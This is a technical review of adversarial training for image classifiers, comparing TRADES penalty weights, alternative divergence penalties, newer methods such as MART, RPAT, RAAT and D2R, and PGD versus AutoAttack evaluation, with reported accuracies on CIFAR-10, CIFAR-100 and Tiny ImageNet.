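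The width effect was clearer on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in 100 classes. There the width-10 network gained 1.57 to 2.50 points of accuracy under each of the four attacks when β rose from 6 to 18, while the width-1 network lost accuracy under all four. The effect nearly vanished in DenseNet, a different architecture, where the wide version's accuracy under PGD was 55.51% at β = 6, 55.85% at 12 and 55.71% at 18.

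Wu and colleagues' best wide model reached 54.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack, 1.65 points more than the original TRADES model. They had also changed the learning-rate schedule to reduce overfitting, so the larger weight cannot be credited with the whole gain.

Wider networks also favoured larger weights when the penalty was the difference between the attacked and the clean loss. Wu and colleagues adapted the objective to allow weights above 1, the natural limit of this form. The best weights were 1.25, 1.75 and 2 at widths 1, 5 and 10, and 2 was the largest they tried. At width 10, raising the weight from 1 to 2 increased robust accuracy from 50.12% to 55.78% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Robust accuracy was measured with PGD, so a gain this large with so little change in clean accuracy is worth checking with AutoAttack.

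### Smaller weights with generated images and squared error

A year later, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) reported in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that smaller weights worked better. They trained a 28-layer network of width 10 on CIFAR-10 and a million images from a generative model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. They also replaced the KL divergence in TRADES with the squared error between the two sets of class probabilities, arguing that the KL divergence makes predictions too smooth.

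| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.28% | 60.13% |
| 3 | 88.60% | 60.89% |
| 4 | 87.89% | 61.11% |
| 5 | 87.19% | 61.05% |
| 6 | 86.64% | 60.78% |

Robust accuracy varied by one point across the whole range of β and peaked near β = 4. Raising β from 2 to 6 increased robust accuracy by 0.65 points and reduced clean accuracy by 2.64 points. On CIFAR-100, raising β from 3 to 4 increased robust accuracy by 0.20 points and reduced clean accuracy by 1.18, whereas Wu and colleagues had found that β = 18 worked better than β = 12 for a width-10 network on the same dataset.

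Width cannot explain the disagreement, because both groups used networks of width 10. The groups differed in the penalty, the data, the attack, the activation function, the length of training and their use of weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the parameters instead of their latest values.

Changing the penalty has an effect even without generated images. Pang and colleagues compared the two penalties in that setting on a ResNet-18 at β = 6. Squared error raised clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50%, while accuracy under AutoAttack went from 49.14% to 49.44%, a difference within the spread between runs. The two versions used different learning rates, each chosen to suit its loss. Because the comparison covers only one weight, it doesn't show which weight works best for either penalty.

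The two measures also differ in scale. The squared error never exceeds the KL divergence, so the same β multiplies a smaller number. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which states that the KL divergence between two sets of probabilities is at least half the square of the sum of their absolute differences. Because the differences add up to zero, the sum of their squares is at most that same quantity. In the earlier two-class example, where the probability of the correct class drops from 0.95 to 0.70, the squared error is 0.125 and the KL divergence is 0.20. No fixed factor converts one weight into the other, because the ratio varies with the predictions. The theory of Pang and colleagues also replaces cross-entropy with squared error in the standard loss, so the term that the penalty is weighed against changes too.

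More data could lower the best weight for a different reason. Wu and colleagues found that robust accuracy on test images falls late in training, and they traced most of that decline to falling stability. A larger β counteracts the loss of stability. A million additional images may do the same, in which case a smaller β could be enough. With extra unlabelled images, their wide model beat an earlier self-training method by 0.49 points under AutoAttack, compared with the 1.65-point gain over TRADES without extra data. This result fits the explanation but supports it only weakly, because both comparisons involve other changes in training.

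The attack may also account for part of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues located their peaks with PGD, and their Carlini–Wagner and Square Attack results rose much less with β on CIFAR-10. The choice of attack explains less on CIFAR-100, where all four attacks favoured the larger weight. Pang and colleagues had no KL runs at β = 2 to 5 with generated images, so we cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the penalty in their sweep. Doing so would require training models with each penalty, with and without the generated images, at weights from about 2 to 18, and testing every model with AutoAttack.

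Within the range of weights that Pang and colleagues tested, data already mattered more than the weight. With a 70-layer network, their method reached 63.35% accuracy under AutoAttack at β = 3 and 63.74% at β = 4. The strongest entry they listed for that architecture, from the 2022 standings on the public leaderboard RobustBench, reached 66.10% with similar clean accuracy. It had used 100 million generated images and five times as many passes through the data.

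### Small weights can inflate PGD results

When the weight is below the usual range, PGD can overestimate the robustness of TRADES models, and clean accuracy does not reveal the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 models repeatedly with the same settings but different random seeds. In some runs, PGD was much less successful than the gradient-free Square Attack, which is a sign of gradient masking. They called a run unstable when accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least eight percentage points higher than accuracy under Square Attack. The table shows the number of unstable runs at a learning rate of 0.1. Tiny ImageNet is a dataset with 200 classes.

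| Dataset and batch size | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 128 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-100, 256 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| CIFAR-100, 512 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, 256 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 256 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

At β = 3, lowering the learning rate to 0.01 with batches of 128 images removed the instability in all ten CIFAR-100 runs, but at β = 1 all ten runs remained unstable.

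The resulting errors are large enough to change which weight looks best. When Li and colleagues lowered the learning rate in stages during training, as most developers do, they got these averages on CIFAR-100:

| β | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.73% | 28.80% | 4.82% |
| 3 | 58.60% | 28.49% | 22.86% |
| 6 | 55.72% | 29.40% | 24.40% |

At β = 1, robust accuracy is under 5% against AutoAttack, but PGD makes this value look like the best of the three, with 0.6 points less robust accuracy than β = 6 and seven points more clean accuracy. Selecting β by PGD accuracy is therefore risky. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) selected it this way for TRADES models on the same dataset. This does not show that those models had the problem, since they used other architectures and the sweep may have led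 to a stable weight.

Li and colleagues trace the instability to the way TRADES compares two predictions of the same model. The training attack searches for an input that raises the divergence between them, and the parameter update then lowers it. The update can do this by making the loss surface so uneven that the attack fails. In one unstable run, the gradient of the KL term spiked in several batches while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. In some epochs, the model classified the attacked training images more accurately than the clean ones, which should not happen if the attack works.

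Some runs recovered on their own after an unusually large parameter update. Li and colleagues imitated this by checking after each epoch how far the attack was from converging and, if it was too far, adding random noise to the images in the next ten batches. This raised the accuracy of unstable runs at β = 3 from 12.92% to 19.99% under AutoAttack, about the same as runs that had been stable from the start. Their accuracy under PGD fell from 27.63% to 24.50% because the masking that had inflated it was gone.

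These findings cast some doubt on the 2019 sweep's results at β = 1 and below. Zhang and colleagues used PGD, a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128. The risk of masking on CIFAR-10 appears small. Li and colleagues saw one unstable run in six at β = 1 with a batch size of 256, but they did not test weights below 1. If masking did occur at these low weights, the true robust accuracy there was lower than the table shows, and the first increases in β raised it by more.

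PGD can also make comparisons between methods misleading. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, retrained three standard methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. One was MART, which treats misclassified training images differently from correctly classified ones. It ranked first under ten-step PGD but last, by a very small margin, under AutoAttack.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
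|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92% | 51.81% | 46.74% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 52.14% | 47.62% |
| MART | 77.93% | 53.61% | 46.70% |

In these runs, TRADES scored 0.88 points higher than plain adversarial training under AutoAttack and 3.25 points lower on clean accuracy. In the older models that Croce and Hein tested, TRADES led by about nine points under AutoAttack. Both comparisons used the same attack, so the attack cannot explain the difference. A likelier reason is that *Robust Alignment* evaluated the best checkpoint from each run, so adversarial training's late decline no longer lowered its score. On CIFAR-100 with the same architecture, adversarial training was slightly ahead of TRADES on both clean accuracy and AutoAttack. TRADES's large lead in 2019 is therefore a poor guide to how much its penalty adds to a current training recipe.

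### Raising the radius instead

A developer who wants more robustness can also train at a larger radius, ε, and leave β unchanged. For small radii, this has a similar effect to raising β. If the penalty is the difference in loss, the bound above limits the weighted penalty to β · ε · K, so doubling either ε or β doubles that limit, as long as K stays the same.

The radius matters more in TRADES. The divergence between the clean and attacked predictions is zero when the two inputs are equal, and so is its gradient, so TRADES starts its attack from a slightly shifted copy of the image to give PGD a direction to follow. Close to the clean input, the divergence grows with the square of the distance. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a log-odds score of 2, a probability of 0.88, and the attack can lower the score in proportion to the radius. If the attack lowers the score to 1.5,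 the KL penalty is about 0.015. Doubling the radius lowers the score to 1 and raises the penalty on this input to about 0.067, the same increase as multiplying β by 4.5.

The comparison fails at larger radii, because only the radius determines which inputs the penalty covers. If a model's prediction is constant up to 8/255 and flips at 9/255, the penalty at a training radius of 8/255 is zero for any value of β. A larger radius can also make the training data impossible to fit. On CIFAR-10 this happens beyond a radius of about 27/255, based on the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues measured, because the permitted changes to two images with different labels begin to overlap. A large β at 8/255 doesn't cause this problem.

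The radius does not have to be the same for every image, either. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255 and left misclassified images unattacked. They then identified boundary images, which the model classified correctly but an attack of only 0.8/255 could flip. Training on these images with a radius of 0.8/255, or with no attack, hardly changed the model's final robustness, and a suitable small radius improved clean accuracy. Reducing the radius in the same way for the remaining images sharply lowered robustness.

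They conclude that full-strength attacks on boundary images add noise and complicate the decision boundary without helping the model classify new images. The network may also have been unable to make many of these images robust at 8/255 anyway, in which case giving up on them sacrificed little robustness. Under either explanation, a minority of images may account for much of the clean accuracy lost in robust training. A lower β would weaken the penalty on those images, but also on all the others, for which full-strength attacks were needed in the experiment.

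## Which difference between clean and attacked predictions should be penalised?

Most of the sweeps of β used TRADES, which measures the difference between the clean and attacked predictions with the KL divergence. Using a different measure changes which images influence training most.

### The TRADES algorithm

Zhang and colleagues train on small batches of images and repeat three steps for each batch. The numbers here come from their CIFAR-10 runs.

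1. Copy each image x and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel value. This gives a first version of the attacked image x′.
2. Compute the gradient, with respect to x′, of the KL divergence between the predictions at x and x′. Move every value of x′ by 0.007 in the direction that raises the divergence, and pull back any value that is now more than 0.031 from the original. Do this ten times.
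3. Hold x′ fixed and compute the standard loss at x plus β times the divergence. Average over the batch and move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the result.

Without the noise in the first step, the attack would have no gradient to follow. A tiny shift is enough, since the attack uses only the sign of each gradient value. The ten moves add up to 0.07, slightly more than the full width of the permitted range (0.062), so any pixel value can reach either end of the range. The attack takes up most of the training time. Zhang and colleagues say adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as training an ordinary model.

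In the third step, both predictions depend on the parameters, so the update can shrink the divergence either by making the attacked prediction more like the clean one or by making the clean prediction less confident. Only the standard loss counteracts this drop in confidence.

Robustness depends heavily on how x′ is chosen. Stability training, a method from 2016, also penalises changes in the model's output, but it gets x′ by adding random noise to x. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, it had 94.64% clean accuracy and 0.15% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. TRADES at β = 6 had 84.92% and 56.61%. An image has thousands of pixel values, so random noise almost never points in the direction an attacker would choose.

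### Why the penalty needs no label

In TRADES, the correct label y appears only in the standard loss. The attack in plain adversarial training lowers the probability of the correct label, while the TRADES attack moves the prediction away from the model's prediction on the clean image. If the model misclassifies the clean image, the TRADES attack may find a point where the prediction is correct, and the penalty then pulls that prediction back towards the wrong one.

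A penalty without labels also has an advantage, because developers can compute it on unlabelled images. This was the main attraction of virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), four years before TRADES. Their penalty is the largest value of

KL( prediction at x ‖ prediction at x + r )

over all changes r whose Euclidean length is at most ε. The attack is "virtual" because the model's own prediction takes the place of the label. Miyato and colleagues mainly wanted better accuracy on ordinary inputs, especially when few training examples had labels.

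Virtual adversarial training uses almost the same penalty as TRADES, but it treats the clean prediction as a constant during the update, so the gradient flows only through the attacked prediction. It also finds the perturbation r with a quick approximation that is accurate only at small radii, whereas TRADES runs a full attack.

### Logit pairing and its failure

Adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018, penalises the distance or squared distance between the logits at x and x′. It finds x′ with an ordinary attack on the label.

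Logits can change a lot with little effect on the probabilities. Suppose a two-class model's log-odds for the correct class fall from 8 to 4 under attack. The probability of that class falls from 0.9997 to 0.982, and the KL divergence is only 0.016. If the two logits sum to zero in each case, the squared distance between the clean and attacked logits is 8. Adding the same constant to both logits at x′ would increase this distance but leave the probabilities unchanged. Much of a logit penalty therefore falls on changes that don't affect the model's answer.

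The method proved much less robust than reported when tested with stronger attacks. On ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, Kannan and colleagues had reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks, which try to produce one particular wrong label. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye repeated the evaluation in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) using PGD attacks with many more steps, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. They also found that the loss surface near an image was sometimes bumpier than in an ordinary network, which makes it harder for an attack with few steps to increase the loss.

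The failure does not prove that logits are the wrong thing to compare, because training can lower any penalty of this kind by hindering the attack used to compute it. Li and colleagues later found the same problem in TRADES at small penalty weights.

### The same predictions under six measures

The remaining measures compare probabilities. Write P for the clean prediction and Q for the attacked one, with sums over the classes.

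- The KL divergence from clean to attacked is the sum of P · ln(P/Q). Swapping P and Q gives the reverse direction.
- The squared error is the sum of (P − Q)².
- The Jensen–Shannon divergence takes the midpoint M = (P + Q)/2 and averages the KL divergences from P to M and from Q to M.
- The Fisher–Rao distance is 2 · arccos of the sum of √(P · Q). The square roots of a set of probabilities always form a vector of length 1, and the distance is twice the angle between two such vectors.

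The table shows these measures for three attacks on a two-class model. The column headings give the probability of the correct class before and after the attack. Each pair of logits again sums to zero.

| Measure | 0.95 → 0.70 | 0.99 → 0.01 | 0.9999 → 0.0001 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, clean to attacked | 0.20 | 4.50 | 9.21 | none |
| KL, attacked to clean | 0.32 | 4.50 | 9.21 | none |
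| Squared error | 0.125 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.059 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Fisher–Rao | 0.71 | 2.74 | 3.10 | 3.14 |
| Squared logit difference | 2.2 | 42 | 170 | none |

A β chosen for one measure does not carry over to another. To match the KL penalty at β = 6, a developer using squared error would need β = 9.6 on the first attack, 14 on the second and 28 on the third.

Training responds to the gradient of the penalty, and the penalties differ more in their gradients than in their values. If the clean prediction is held fixed, and p and q are the probabilities of the correct class before and after the attack, then the KL divergence changes with the attacked log-odds at a rate of p − q, and the squared error at a rate of 4(p − q) · q(1 − q). For the drop from 0.95 to 0.70, these rates are similar, at 0.25 and 0.21. For the reversal from 0.99 to 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.04.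 The KL gradient is therefore largest on images where the attack almost completely reverses the prediction, while the squared-error gradient is close to zero there. The Jensen–Shannon and Fisher–Rao measures also have small gradients on these images, with rates of 0.02 and 0.10, because any measure with an upper limit must flatten as it approaches that limit.

Zhang and colleagues note that the two predictions in their penalty can be swapped. The order matters most when an attack makes a confident model unsure. If the attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.50, the divergence from clean to attacked is 0.64 and the reverse is 1.61. The reverse divergence is large whenever the attacked prediction assigns substantial probability to a class that had almost none in the clean prediction. A model can reduce it by being less certain on clean images, so penalising it seems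 more likely to lower confidence.

### MART's weighting by misclassification

MART, introduced in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020), keeps the KL divergence but gives each image its own weight. Its loss is

attacked loss + β · (1 − p) · KL( prediction at x ‖ prediction at x′ ),

where p is again the probability of the correct class on the clean image. The attacked loss is cross-entropy at x′ with an extra term that lowers the most probable wrong class. For the drop from 0.95 to 0.70, TRADES at β = 6 adds 1.2 to the loss and MART adds 0.06. An image whose correct class has a clean probability of 0.30 keeps 70% of the penalty. Because MART also trains on the label at x′, it does not simply stabilise a wrong answer on such an image.

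In the ResNet-18 comparison from Wang and colleagues' *Robust Alignment*, MART ranked first under PGD and last under AutoAttack. The paper found the same pattern with a wider network, WideResNet-28-10. MART's accuracy was 58.47% under ten-step PGD, ahead of TRADES at 57.15%, but 50.89% under AutoAttack, behind TRADES at 51.88%. MART's clean accuracy was also 2.57 points lower than TRADES's. On Tiny ImageNet, the wider network trained with MART led TRADES under AutoAttack, by 21.07% to 20.02%, but its clean accuracy was 5.57 points lower.

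MART's advantage on CIFAR-10 therefore seems specific to PGD. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the weighting, because MART also replaces the loss on clean inputs with a loss on attacked inputs.

### The over-smoothing argument

TRADES and MART both treat any change in the prediction within the radius as an error. Pang and colleagues argue that this is a mistake built into the usual definition of robust error, and that it causes part of the trade-off with accuracy. Written in terms of probabilities, the usual error is the average over inputs x of the largest value of

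KL( true label probabilities at x ‖ model's prediction at x′ ).

The two sides of the comparison refer to different inputs, x and x′. If the true probabilities change between these inputs, a model that reproduces those probabilities perfectly still has a positive robust error.

Suppose two equally common inputs, A and B, lie within ε of each other. Inputs like A belong to the first class 90% of the time and inputs like B 50% of the time. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has a robust error of 0.37 at A and 0.51 at B, or 0.44 on average. The lowest possible average is 0.10, which a model reaches by answering 70% for both. The best model under this definition therefore doesn't distinguish A from B. Pang and colleagues call this effect "an overcorrection towards smoothness".

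Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the model's prediction at x′ with the true probabilities at x′. Under SCORE, the exact model has an error of zero, and the model that always answers 70% has an error of 0.12. In a one-dimensional test with 60,000 training examples, a small network came close to the true probabilities when trained on SCORE but did not converge to them when trained on the usual error.

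However, training on SCORE directly would require the gradient of the true probabilities around a photograph, which nobody knows. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this gradient with generative methods, but the estimates were too noisy to use easily.

### A bound from distance metrics

They get around this problem by replacing the KL divergence with a distance metric D. A metric is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two predictions is never larger than the distance by way of a third. For any x and x′, this gives

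D(truth at x′, model at x′) ≤ D(truth at x′, truth at x) + D(truth at x, model at x′).

Let C be the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the radius, as measured by D. It depends only on the data. Taking the maximum over x′ and averaging over x leads to their theorem:

| usual robust error − C | ≤ SCORE ≤ usual robust error + C.

Lowering the usual error lowers the upper bound on SCORE, but once the error is below C, lowering it further raises the minimum possible SCORE. In the example, let D be the difference in the probability of the first class, so C is 0.4. The exact model has a usual error of 0.4 and a SCORE of 0. The model that always answers 70% has a usual error of 0.2 and a SCORE of 0.2, the smallest that the theorem allows.

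Pang and colleagues suggest this could explain why robust accuracy declines late in adversarial training. In a toy run with C at about 0.12, SCORE began to rise when the usual error reached that value. They present the explanation as an insight to explore, not as conclusive.

The theory does not clearly favour squared error over the KL divergence. Neither is a metric. A second theorem extends the bound to squared error because it is the square of a metric, but Pinsker's inequality gives a similar bound for KL. With the sum of absolute differences as D, SCORE differs from C by at most √(2 × the usual KL error). A third result shows that, for any metric and any β of at least 1, the TRADES objective lies between the usual robust error and 1 + 2β times that error. At β = 6 the upper bound is 13 times the lower, so these bounds are loose.

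How much over-smoothing matters for photographs depends on C, which Pang and colleagues say they cannot compute precisely for real data. They expect it to be larger for more complex datasets. But a change of 8/255 is barely visible, and Yang and colleagues found that even the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are almost seven radii apart. The true label probabilities therefore probably change little within the radius, which would make C small and the two definitions nearly equivalent. A simpler reason to expect the penalties to differ is that squared error gives less weight to images on which the attack already succeeds. Pang and colleagues similarly note that the logarithm in the KL divergence may concentrate the gradient on examples the model has not learned.

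### How well squared error works

Pang and colleagues first compared eight losses in plain adversarial training, where the loss measures the gap between the label and the attacked prediction. For each loss, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at three learning rates, and the table shows the run with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD.

| Loss | Clean accuracy | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 80.59% | 54.63% |
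| KL divergence | 82.74% | 53.02% |
| Euclidean distance | 77.98% | 52.74% |
| Sum of absolute differences, squared | 81.49% | 52.00% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 81.27% | 51.85% |
| Sum of absolute differences | 70.02% | 47.76% |
| Square root of Jensen–Shannon | 68.50% | 46.49% |
| Largest absolute difference | 65.65% | 46.36% |

The four true metrics, to which the first theorem applies directly, had the four lowest clean accuracies, and three of them were also far behind on robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues attribute this to how metrics grow with the size of the error, so they recommend using squared metrics instead. At half the learning rate, squared error balanced clean and robust accuracy better, with 83.38% clean accuracy and 54.01% under PGD.

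Squared error had a smaller advantage under AutoAttack. Over five runs of plain adversarial training, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.39% to 49.41% and lowered clean accuracy from 82.46% to 82.13%. In TRADES at β = 6, it raised clean accuracy by 2.03 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.30 points. Capping the loss on each training step raised all four accuracies by another 0.1 to 0.7 points.

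Some of the improvement in TRADES could come from the smaller scale of squared error, which acts like a lower β. In the 2019 sweep, lowering β from 5 to 3 on a ResNet-18 raised clean accuracy by 2.10 points and lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.97 points. At that rate, squared error's clean gain of 2.03 points should have come with a loss of almost a point of robust accuracy. Robust accuracy did not fall, so squared error seems to offer a real but modest improvement over retuning β. The estimate is rough because the sweep used a different attack and an older training recipe.

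With generated images, a lower β explains more of the gain. Rebuffi and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10, trained with the KL penalty and a million generated images, had 85.97% clean accuracy and 60.73% under AutoAttack. With squared error at β = 6, Pang and colleagues improved on these figures by 0.67 and 0.05 points. Lowering β to 4 added another 1.25 and 0.33 points, so about two thirds of the clean gain came from lowering β. However, Pang and colleagues used half as many passes through the data and a smaller batch, which they expected to hold their model back.

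They also concede that, although SCORE reconciles accuracy and robustness on average over the whole data distribution, the two can still conflict when the training set is limited. Their experiments train on squared error instead, because SCORE cannot be minimised directly.

### RPAT and smooth changes

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, also object to forcing the two predictions together. They measured how far the logits of a ResNet-18 moved under attack. In networks trained on clean or randomly perturbed images, successful attacks moved the logits further than failed ones did, but after adversarial training, successful attacks moved them less. Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training makes the model too insensitive to changes in the hardest images, and that the decision boundary is left too close to those images.

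A simpler explanation is that an image near the boundary needs only a small change to cross it. Wang and Liu also sorted images by whether the model classified them correctly under attack, so the failures include images that it misclassified before any attack. Those make up about a third of the failures at the accuracies they report for plain adversarial training.

Their method, RPAT, adds a penalty on uneven change. It takes the point x̃ halfway between x and x′ and compares the change in logits over the first half of the path with the change over the second half. With z for the logits, the penalty is the mean squared difference between

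[ z(x̃) − z(x) ] / 0.5 and [ z(x′) − z(x̃) ] / 0.5.

The penalty measures how far the logits depart from a straight line along the path from x to x′. If the log-odds go from 4 at x to 0 at the midpoint and −4 at x′, the penalty is zero even though the predicted class has changed. A linear model always has a penalty of zero, however fragile it is. The penalty can therefore improve robustness only when combined with an attacked loss or another robustness penalty.

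Wang and Liu added it to several existing methods on a ResNet-18 and averaged the results over three runs. They kept β at 6 for TRADES. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and method | Without RPAT | With RPAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.20% / 48.00% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 79.67% / 47.62% | 80.02% / 47.47% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.22% / 24.88% |
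| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 55.39% / 24.51% | 57.50% / 25.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, TRADES | 46.75% / 16.60% | 48.77% / 16.92% |

For TRADES on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 0.35 points and robustness fell by 0.15 points, as would happen with a slightly lower β. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, both clean and robust accuracy rose, which a move along the usual trade-off would not explain. But β = 6 may have been a poor choice for those two datasets, since Wang and Liu kept it fixed for all three.

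RPAT gave similar results on CIFAR-10 whether it used mean squared error, KL, Jensen–Shannon or cosine similarity as the distance. Adding RPAT to ReBAT, a stronger training recipe from 2023, raised clean accuracy by 0.54 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.28 points with a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18.

### RAAT and interpolation

The method in *Robust Alignment*, RAAT, combines the smaller radius for boundary images with another penalty. Wang and colleagues make two randomly altered copies of each training image, a and b, and attack both to get a′ and b′. They then mix the attacked copies pixel by pixel, in proportions w and 1 − w, and penalise the difference between

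prediction at w · a′ + (1 − w) · b′ and w · (prediction at a) + (1 − w) · (prediction at b).

They prove that when the radius is close to zero, the penalty depends only on the model's second and higher derivatives, so a linear model would have no penalty in that limit, as in RPAT. At a normal radius, the attacks on a and b also affect the result, so the penalty does respond to the model's sensitivity.

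On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, RAAT had 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% accuracy under AutoAttack, which are 0.77 and 1.20 points higher than plain adversarial training. It beat an earlier method that also makes predictions agree across altered copies by 0.27 and 0.22 points, about the spread between runs. Adding RAAT to ReBAT raised the two accuracies by 0.67 and 0.93 points. All these figures are for the full method, so the smaller radius may account for some of the gains.

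### D2R and a second network

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *D2R*, train two networks together. A small guide network g learns from labelled clean images, and a larger target network t learns from the guide. The loss is

cross-entropy of g(x) + squared error between g(x) and t(x′) + α · KL( g(x) ‖ t(x′) ) + b · | KL( t(x) ‖ g(x) ) − KL( g(x) ‖ t(x) ) |.

The last term is meant to make the two networks' clean predictions agree, but it measures only the difference between the KL divergences in the two directions. If the guide gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and the target gives it 0.01, both divergences equal 4.50 and the term is zero, even though the networks strongly disagree.

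An ablation on CIFAR-10 shows the effect of each weight on a WideResNet-34-10.

| Setting | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0, b = 1 | 88.35% | 52.80% |
| α = 20, b = 1 | 86.48% | 53.52% |
| α = 30, b = 1 | 85.87% | 53.87% |
| α = 30, b = 20 | 86.00% | 54.04% |
| α = 30, b = 20, attack uses both networks | 85.68% | 54.65% |

Liu and colleagues write that clean and robust accuracy both rise with α, but in their figures clean accuracy falls. Increasing α from 0 to 30 raised robust accuracy by 1.07 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.48 points, so α trades one for the other, like any other penalty weight. The attack that uses both networks improved robustness more than the last term did.

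The finished D2R model had almost the same clean accuracy as the TRADES entry in the same paper (85.72%), and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.25 points higher than that entry's 53.40%. Wu and colleagues had already reached 54.73% under AutoAttack with a TRADES network of this size by using a larger β and a different learning-rate schedule, though their wide networks with large penalty weights had clean accuracies of only about 82% to 84%. D2R therefore appears to improve on retuning TRADES, but it requires training a second network.

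### Differences between baselines

Results for the same baseline can differ by more than the gains from a new penalty. The models below are all ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The two TRADES baselines share the same β, learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs.

| Source | Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | TRADES, KL | 81.47% | 49.14% |
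| Pang and colleagues | TRADES, squared error | 83.50% | 49.44% |
| Wang and Liu | TRADES, KL | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| Wang and Liu | adversarial training with RPAT | 83.20% | 48.00% |
| Wang and colleagues | RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |

The baselines differ by 1.80 points of clean accuracy and 1.52 points under AutoAttack, perhaps because the groups used different code and different rules for choosing the final checkpoint. Neither RPAT nor RAAT gained as much as 1.52 points of robustness over its own baseline. TRADES with squared error has about the same clean accuracy as both of them and is roughly 1.5 points more robust. Because the code differs as well, these results don't establish that squared error is the better penalty, but it is easy to try before a more elaborate method, since only the loss formula has to change.

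## Can a penalty on the input gradient replace the attack?

Every penalty in the last section needs an attacked input x′, and finding one takes most of the training time. Gradient penalties avoid this search by using the input gradient at the clean input. Computing it takes one extra backward pass, the calculation that works back through a network to find derivatives.

### The first-order estimate

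Write g for the input gradient at x and δ for the attacker's change to x. For a small change,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ,

where g · δ multiplies each derivative by the change in its input value and adds up the results. The attacker wants the δ within the radius that makes this sum largest. Under the maximum norm, each value can move by ε independently of the others, so the best choice moves every value by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign. The sum is then ε times the total of the absolute derivatives, which is the ℓ1 norm of g. Under the Euclidean norm, the best δ points along g, and the sum is ε times the Euclidean length of g.

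Both results are cases of a dual norm. The dual norm of g, written ‖g‖*, is the largest value that g · δ can take when δ has a norm of at most 1. The ℓ1 norm is the dual of the maximum norm, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. For any other ℓp norm, the dual is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Whatever the norm,

worst loss within ε ≈ L(x) + ε · ‖g‖*.

This is the general objective with R = ‖g‖* and β = ε, so the penalty has a natural weight. This weight also avoids the problem of units, because rescaling the pixel values changes g and ε by opposite factors and leaves ε‖g‖* the same.

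We can check the estimate on a small logistic classifier with weights (2, −1), input (1, 0.5) and correct label +1. The score is 2 · 1 − 1 · 0.5 = 1.5, so the correct label has probability 0.818 and the clean loss is ln(1 + e^−1.5) = 0.201. The input gradient is −(1 − 0.818) times the weights, or (−0.365, 0.182), and its ℓ1 norm is 0.547. The exact worst case is easy to find because an attack of radius ε in the maximum norm can lower the score by at most 3ε.

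| ε | Clean loss | First-order estimate | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.201 | 0.256 | 0.263 |
| 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.475 | 0.693 |

At ε = 0.5, the attack lowers the score to zero, so the model gives both classes equal probability. The first-order estimate misses almost half of the rise in loss because the loss gets steeper as the score falls, and the estimate ignores that curvature.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) used this estimate in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* to prove that, to first order, adversarial training on an even mixture of clean and attacked inputs is the same as penalising ‖g‖* with a weight of ε/2. This agrees with the earlier conversion, in which the even mixture puts a weight of 0.5 on the difference in loss. Goodfellow and colleagues' training with FGSM is therefore approximately an ℓ1 penalty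 on the gradient.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that in almost all common architectures, the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient at the start of training grows with the square root of the number of input values. A 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so its initial norm would be about seven times as large. In their experiments, this dependence remained after both ordinary and PGD training, but weakened as they regularised more strongly.

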